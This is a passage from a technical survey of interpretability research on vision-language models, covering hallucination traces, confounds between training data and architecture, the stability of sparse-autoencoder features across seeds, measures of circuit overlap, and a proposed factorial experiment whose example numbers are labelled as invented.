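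In another trace, the model said that a six-fingered hand had five fingers. A visual feature for a hand led directly to features for the number five, and the graph contained no feature for six. Yang and colleagues suggest that the encoder may not represent the extra finger strongly enough, or that the model may ignore it. Qwen3-VL made a similar error with Wang and colleagues' picture of a three-legged peacock. In both models, recognising a familiar object seems to favour the usual number of parts over the number in the picture.

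Damianos and colleagues tested whether the shape of a traced graph could show when Gemma-3-4B was describing something false. They measured five properties of the graphs for 150 answers. One was the average distance between connected tokens, which was 64.5 for false answers and 69.6 for correct ones. A classifier using all five properties did better than random guessing, scoring 0.68 on a measure where guessing should give 0.5, but it could not identify false answers reliably.

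Yang and colleagues note that they studied only one model and that Gemma's encoder and two-way attention between image tokens may have complicated their traces. The second study uses a different test set and its own transcoders, but it does not cover a second training recipe.

### Which findings recur

| Finding | Where it has appeared | What can be concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Details of an object stay near its patches | LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-Phi, Gemma 3 | Repeated across data regimes, with encoders trained on similar objectives |
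| Image and text versions of a task use mostly different components | Qwen2-VL, Pixtral, Gemma 3 | Repeated across data regimes with one method |
| Image vectors fit text better in later layers | Frozen Gemma 2, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL, Pixtral, Gemma 3 | Repeated across data regimes, but the depth varies |
| The layers where access to the image matters | BLIP, LLaVA, Llama 3.2 Vision | Results differ, but so do the architectures and methods |
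| The share of visual tokens that decode to the right object | LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL | Results differ, with no controlled comparison of data |
| Image information reaches the question in two transfers | LLaVA models | Tested in one broad data regime |
| Early feed-forward layers matter most for facts about an image | LLaVA, multimodal Phi-2 | Tested in one broad data regime |
| The last visual tokens summarise the image | LLaVA | Disputed within one data regime |
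| Hallucinations leave a trace in the shape of the graph | Gemma 3 | Weak evidence from one data regime |

Repeating a measurement across models doesn't remove any bias in it. Nikankin and colleagues' similarity scores compare image and text vectors at the same layer, so, like the logit lens and Venhoff and colleagues' SAEs, they can miss the matches that *LatentLens* found between image vectors and words from other layers. The apparent move towards language may therefore partly reflect a poor choice of comparison in the early layers. Back-patching suggests that later image vectors are more useful to the model, but it doesn't show that this is because they resemble words.

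The readability figures also don't isolate the effect of training data. When Neo and colleagues repeated their logit-lens test on Qwen2-VL-2B, 6.5% of the tokens decoded to the correct object, compared with 23.7% in LLaVA-1.5. The models differ in their training data, but also in size, encoder and language backbone. Models built on Qwen2 were also hard to read in *LatentLens*, so the lower figure could come from the language model rather than the images Qwen2-VL was trained on.

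Repeating Zhang and colleagues' knockouts on Gemma 3 would be a useful test of the two transfers through the question, because knockouts give firmer evidence than the attention patterns that dos Santos and colleagues compared. If both transfers appeared in Gemma 3, they could not depend on LLaVA's sequence of captions and instructions. If either was missing, the cause could be Gemma's two-way attention between image tokens rather than its training data.

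## Separating the effect of data from other differences between models

Most comparisons of VLMs change the training data and several other things at once, even when a study covers only one model. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model that receives images through cross-attention. Its developers trained it in four stages of pre-training and two of supervised fine-tuning. The table shows the first stage and the last two.

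| Stage | Tokens | Average tokens per sample | Longest sequence | Weights updated | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment on captions and text in images | 150.3 billion | 685 | 8K | Projection and cross-attention layers | 0.0002 |
| Instruction tuning | 102.8 billion | 13,500 | 128K | All | 0.00001 |
| Tuning for real-time use | 34.8 billion | 62,000 | 256K | All | 0.00004 |

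If a new attention pattern appeared between the first stage and the last, it could have come from the new data, but also from two other changes: the average sample became about 90 times as long, and the developers unfroze most of the network.

### What changes along with the data

| What differs | How it can look like an effect of the data |
|---|---|
| Language backbone | Visual tokens decode to words more often in some backbones than in others. If the readable model also had longer captions, the captions get the credit. |
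| Connector | A connector that squeezes an image into 32 vectors may lose the positions of objects. A failed probe for position then seems to result from captions that omit "left" and "behind". |
| Frozen weights | Developers often train only the connector on captions, but the whole backbone on instructions. Text circuits that survive the caption stage then look like a result of using captions. |
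| Number of training tokens | Some features may grow stronger with any further training. The kind of data gets the credit for its quantity. |
| Image resolution | A price tag may be a blur at 224 pixels and legible at 448. The model with sharper input seems to have practised reading more. |
| Context length | A prompt can exceed one model's limit, as eight examples probably did in LLaVA-1.5. The failure looks like a lack of interleaved data. |
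| Prompt format | A model may fail because the question has an unfamiliar layout. The failure looks like missing knowledge. |

These differences can also hide a real effect, for example when the model with better data has a weaker backbone. Statistical adjustment helps only if the factors vary separately. If every model trained on interleaved documents also has an unfrozen backbone, adjustment cannot separate their effects.

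### Prompts and SAE data that the researcher chooses

Researchers can also introduce a confound through their choice of prompt format. Suppose one checkpoint was trained only on captions and another on dialogues, and both are given a question with dialogue markers around it. The caption model was not trained on these markers, so a circuit found in it may only reflect how it processes unfamiliar input. A caption-style prompt would instead put the dialogue model at a disadvantage. It is safer to test both models in both formats and check whether the difference remains.

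The markers can carry important information. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a research post about text-only models, studied how the small chat model Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat refuses harmful requests. The two features most closely tied to refusal were active on the chat format's control tokens at the end of the request, so leaving out the format would have removed the positions where they appear. Special tokens can also cause an SAE to fail. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports that SAEs trained on one version of a model failed on unusually long activation vectors in the other, such as those at the start of a sequence. These vectors made up less than 1% of activations but caused errors that spread.

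An SAE also depends on the images and questions used to train it. Batra and colleagues trained theirs on VQAv2, and *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the same choice for LLaVA-MORE. Each VQAv2 question concerns a single photograph, so an SAE trained on this dataset gains little from having a feature for "the previous picture". The SAE may lack this feature even if the model has it, which would be a serious problem in a study of interleaved data.

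*Line of Sight* (2025) describes SAEs trained on 1.2 million images with captions. Two SAEs trained on the same model would probably learn different dictionaries if one used captions and the other used questions.

The refusal experiment suggests how large this effect can be. The researchers trained two SAEs on the chat model, one on web text and one on conversations. Both used the same settings and 400 million tokens of data in the chat format. When tested on conversations, the web-text SAE explained 75% of the variation in the activations and the conversation SAE explained 81%, a modest difference. But it took more than 32 features from the web-text SAE to reconstruct the direction associated with refusal better than a single feature from the conversation SAE did.

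They also trained SAEs on the base model, before chat tuning. The base-model SAE trained on conversations reconstructed the refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on web text, so the SAE's data mattered more than the version of the model. However, the experiment covered only one small model, and it used one SAE per condition, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between random seeds.

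### Features that change with the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this measure, 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, and 42% between SAEs with about 33,000 features trained on the smaller Pythia 160M. Many of the unshared features still had clear interpretations, so a convincing description of a feature doesn't mean that another SAE would contain it.

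Changing an SAE's training data seems to affect its features more than changing its random seed. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a post about GPT-2 small, reports that about 55% of features matched across seeds in dictionaries of 12,288 features. Only 6% to 29% matched across datasets, and the match was lowest between simple stories and varied web text.

The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, training on 5 million tokens gave fairly similar reconstruction, but only 2% of the features met Paulo and Belrose's standard for a match. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

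Batra and colleagues' 50,000 questions supply only half a million text activations if each has about ten tokens, but their SAEs had less to learn because they started from an already trained dictionary. This shared starting point probably also explains why the SAEs from their two seeds matched so closely. The match therefore doesn't show that SAEs trained from scratch would find the same features.

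The instability may matter less than these figures suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on GPT-2. For each feature direction $d_i$ in one SAE, they estimated the probability that it reappears in another:

$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_j \cos\left(d_i,d_j^{(k)}\right)\ge 0.7\right]$$

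Here $N$ is the number of other SAEs, and the bracket equals 1 if SAE $k$ contains a close match and 0 otherwise. The average was about 0.75. Features that almost never reappeared were less important. Switching off many of them did much less damage than switching off a quarter as many stable ones. As a group, they also covered nearly the same region of the activation space in every SAE. SAEs trained with different seeds had largely divided this region in different ways, so a feature missing from one SAE may still be present in the model.

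*Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast in SigLIP 2, whose image encoder many VLMs use. Across five seeds, the average similarity between matched features was 0.16 for all 4,096 features but 0.92 for the 512 most active. The most active features also changed little when the SAE's training data varied from five images per text to five texts per image. Rare features, such as one for yaks, were unreliable.

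The features that researchers select as important for a task may not be stable across seeds. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which examines models that control robots, at most two of the five top-ranked features matched between seeds, although overall measures of SAE quality were stable. Very small SAEs are more reliable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3% of features matched across five seeds in an SAE with only 15 features. Studies that use larger SAEs to identify important features should train several and report how often each feature reappears.

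*FaithfulSAE* (2025) proposes training SAEs on text the model generates instead of an external dataset. This may improve stability across seeds, but the SAEs for different VLMs would then have different training data, which would bring back the confound.

### Measuring whether two models work alike

The overlap measure that Shukor and Cord and Nikankin and colleagues used is called intersection over union. For two circuits with component sets $A$ and $B$, it is

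$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

This measure penalises differences in size. Nikankin and colleagues' circuits in Qwen2-VL contained 2.4% of the model's components for text and 7.4% for images, so their IoU can't exceed 0.32 even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller. *The Validation Gap* (2025) and *Circuit Compositions* (2024) also report intersection over minimum, which divides by the size of the smaller circuit and would give 1 in that case. But a very large circuit contains almost any small one by chance. The shared part may also be too small to do the task. In *The Validation Gap*, the smaller circuit always shared at least 75% of its connections with the larger, but keeping only the shared connections generally lowered performance.

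To compare how two models rank their attention heads, researchers can use Spearman's correlation:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_h d_h^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of heads and $d_h$ is the difference between head $h$'s two ranks. Most heads barely affect a given task, so the order of the unimportant ones is mostly noise. Suppose two models with 576 heads share the ten most important heads in exactly the same order, while the rest are in random order. The expected correlation is only 0.05. Counting the heads that appear in both top-ten lists avoids this, but the result depends on where the list ends. Rankings can also agree because some heads are active in almost any task, so an unrelated task makes a useful baseline.

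For two SAEs with $F$ features each, the average decoder cosine after matching is

$$\max_{P}\;\frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\cos\left(d_i,d'_{P(i)}\right)$$

where $P$ assigns each feature a different partner. The average can be low because of rare features that hardly matter, as in SigLIP 2. It can also be high because one SAE started as a copy of the other. The similarity between two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds shows how much agreement to expect when the model hasn't changed.

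A more direct test runs one model's circuit in the other. The researcher finds a circuit $C_A$ in model A, keeps only the corresponding components active in model B, and compares the accuracy with that of B's own circuit $C_B$:

$$\text{loss}=\mathrm{Acc}_B(C_B)-\mathrm{Acc}_B(C_A)$$

Suppose model B scores 50% with all the relevant components switched off, 74% with its own circuit and 62% with A's. Using A's circuit instead of B's own loses 12 points, and it recovers half as much accuracy above the 50% baseline. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) uses a similar normalisation to compare circuits for different tasks.

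The loss can be small just because B's own circuit is poor. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), 17 of the 59 circuits produced by one method recovered less than 30% of the model's performance on the kind of data used to find them, and four did no better than a model with everything switched off. A large loss may also mean only that the test is harder for B, so the loss should be reported with B's normal accuracy and the result for a random circuit of the same size.

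All these measures assume that the parts of the two models correspond. This is reasonable for two models tuned from the same backbone, because training usually changes each head gradually from the same starting point. But head 5 in layer 12 of Vicuna has no particular relation to head 5 in layer 12 of Qwen. With different backbones, the overlap between the two models' circuits could be no better than chance, and A's circuit could fail in B, even if both models solve the task in the same way.

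Feature directions have the same problem. Two unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in absolute value, and the directions for the same concept in two independently trained models may be no more similar. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes learning a map from one model's vectors to the other's before comparing features. The map is learned from examples, so it may translate concepts missing from those examples poorly.

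Crosscoders need no matching step, but Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the training method can make a shared concept look unique to one model. When models have different backbones, it may be safer to compare the effects of the same intervention, such as blocking attention from the image to the question.

### Varying data and freezing separately

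A factorial design tests every combination of the factors of interest. For example, researchers could start from one backbone, encoder and connector design and train versions on captions, instructions or interleaved documents, with the backbone either frozen or trained. Three seeds per combination would give 18 models, all with the same image resolution, context length and learning-rate schedule.

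Datasets with equal total token counts can differ in how many images and how much scored text they contain. At 576 tokens per image, a billion tokens would cover about 1.7 million images with 27-token captions, or 1.1 million images with as much text per image as in OBELICS. The interleaved documents would provide about eight times as much scored text. It would be better to match both the number of images and the number of scored text tokens, perhaps by using long captions.

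The researchers could then show each model labelled photographs of two dogs, Biscuit and Max, followed by another photograph of one of them. They would block attention to the earlier photograph of the same dog and record how many percentage points the model's accuracy fell. The results below are invented.

| Training data | Backbone frozen (three seeds) | Mean | Backbone trained (three seeds) | Mean |
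|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 5, 7, 9 | 7 |
| Instructions | 4, 6, 8 | 6 | 8, 10, 12 | 10 |
| Interleaved documents | 7, 9, 11 | 9 | 17, 20, 23 | 20 |

Within the six groups, the seeds have a pooled standard deviation of 2.1 points. This gives the 95% margins in the last column.

| Effect | Calculation | Points | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved documents instead of captions | (9 + 20)/2 − (4 + 7)/2 | 9.0 | ±2.6 |
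| Instructions instead of captions | (6 + 10)/2 − (4 + 7)/2 | 2.5 | ±2.6 |
| Freezing the backbone | (4 + 6 + 9)/3 − (7 + 10 + 20)/3 | −6.0 | ±2.1 |
| Interaction of freezing with interleaved documents or captions | (20 − 7) − (9 − 4) | 8.0 | ±5.2 |

Interleaved documents add 5 points when the backbone is frozen and 13 when it is trained. Because of this interaction, the average of 9 describes neither case well. Instructions might have a small effect, but the difference is too close to the variation between seeds to be sure. With only one seed per group, the trained caption model could have scored 9 and the trained instruction model 8, which would reverse their order.

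A comparison of finished models could easily pair a model trained on captions with a frozen backbone and one trained on interleaved documents with an unfrozen backbone, and find a 16-point difference. Changing the data alone would account for only 5 of those points, and training the backbone alone for 3. The other 8 appear only when both change. VILA's freezing experiment varied whether the backbone was trained within a single data regime, so it could not measure such an interaction.

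A caption model that can hardly name the dogs has little accuracy to lose, so the researchers should also report its normal accuracy. If they use SAEs, they need to train several on each of the 18 models to separate differences between SAE seeds from differences between model seeds.

Eighteen runs as long as LLaVA-1.5's training would take about 20 days on the same eight processors, which some academic groups could afford.

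### Cheaper comparisons and the models available for them

Researchers can also follow one model through its saved checkpoints. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) used 33 checkpoints from 20,000 training steps, spaced most closely at the start. If a mechanism appears just after the training data change, the new data may be the cause, but the model has also seen more tokens by then. Its learning rate and the weights being updated may have changed at the same time, as in MOSS-VL. A mechanism that was already growing before the switch is probably not due to the new data alone. To test whether the new data matter, researchers could resume from the checkpoint before the switch and train on the old data under the new settings.

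Pairs of base and tuned models are easier to find, but the two models differ in prompt format and often in sequence length, as well as in training data. The published base model also may not be the one the developers tuned. *Coopshift* (2026), which studies text-only models, notes that the listed parent of the tuned SmolLM2 is an 8K-context model, while the base model in the study is a different published checkpoint. Some of the difference between the base and tuned models could therefore come from training on longer contexts.

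Small synthetic models, such as those of Huang et al. and Buzeta et al., make a full factorial design practical. They remove most of the confounds, but do not show whether a large model trained on real photographs would learn the same solution.

Several open releases provide useful checkpoints.

| Release | What is available | What remains confounded |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | Major intermediate checkpoints, a checkpoint for each post-training stage, the training data and the code | Kind of data, order and amount of training |
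| MOSS-VL (2026) | Base, instruction-tuned and real-time models | Data, sequence length and learning rate |
| PaliGemma 2 (2024) and its mix version (2025) | Pretrained and tuned models | Data and familiarity with the test format |
| OLMo 3 (2025), text only | Intermediate pre-training checkpoints, and base and tuned versions | Kind of text and amount of training |

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also uses two older text-only series from the LLM360 project, Amber and Crystal. Both have 7 billion parameters, but Amber's training data are mostly natural language, while Crystal's emphasise code. Training both on the same images would help show how a backbone's text data affect the VLM, though any other differences between the two series could also affect the results.

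*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the most useful release for studying the effect of image data, because outside researchers can change a stage of the training as well as inspect its result. They could continue training one copy of an intermediate checkpoint on captions and another on interleaved documents. The copies would share their backbone, connector and earlier training, so measures that require matching components would be easier to interpret.
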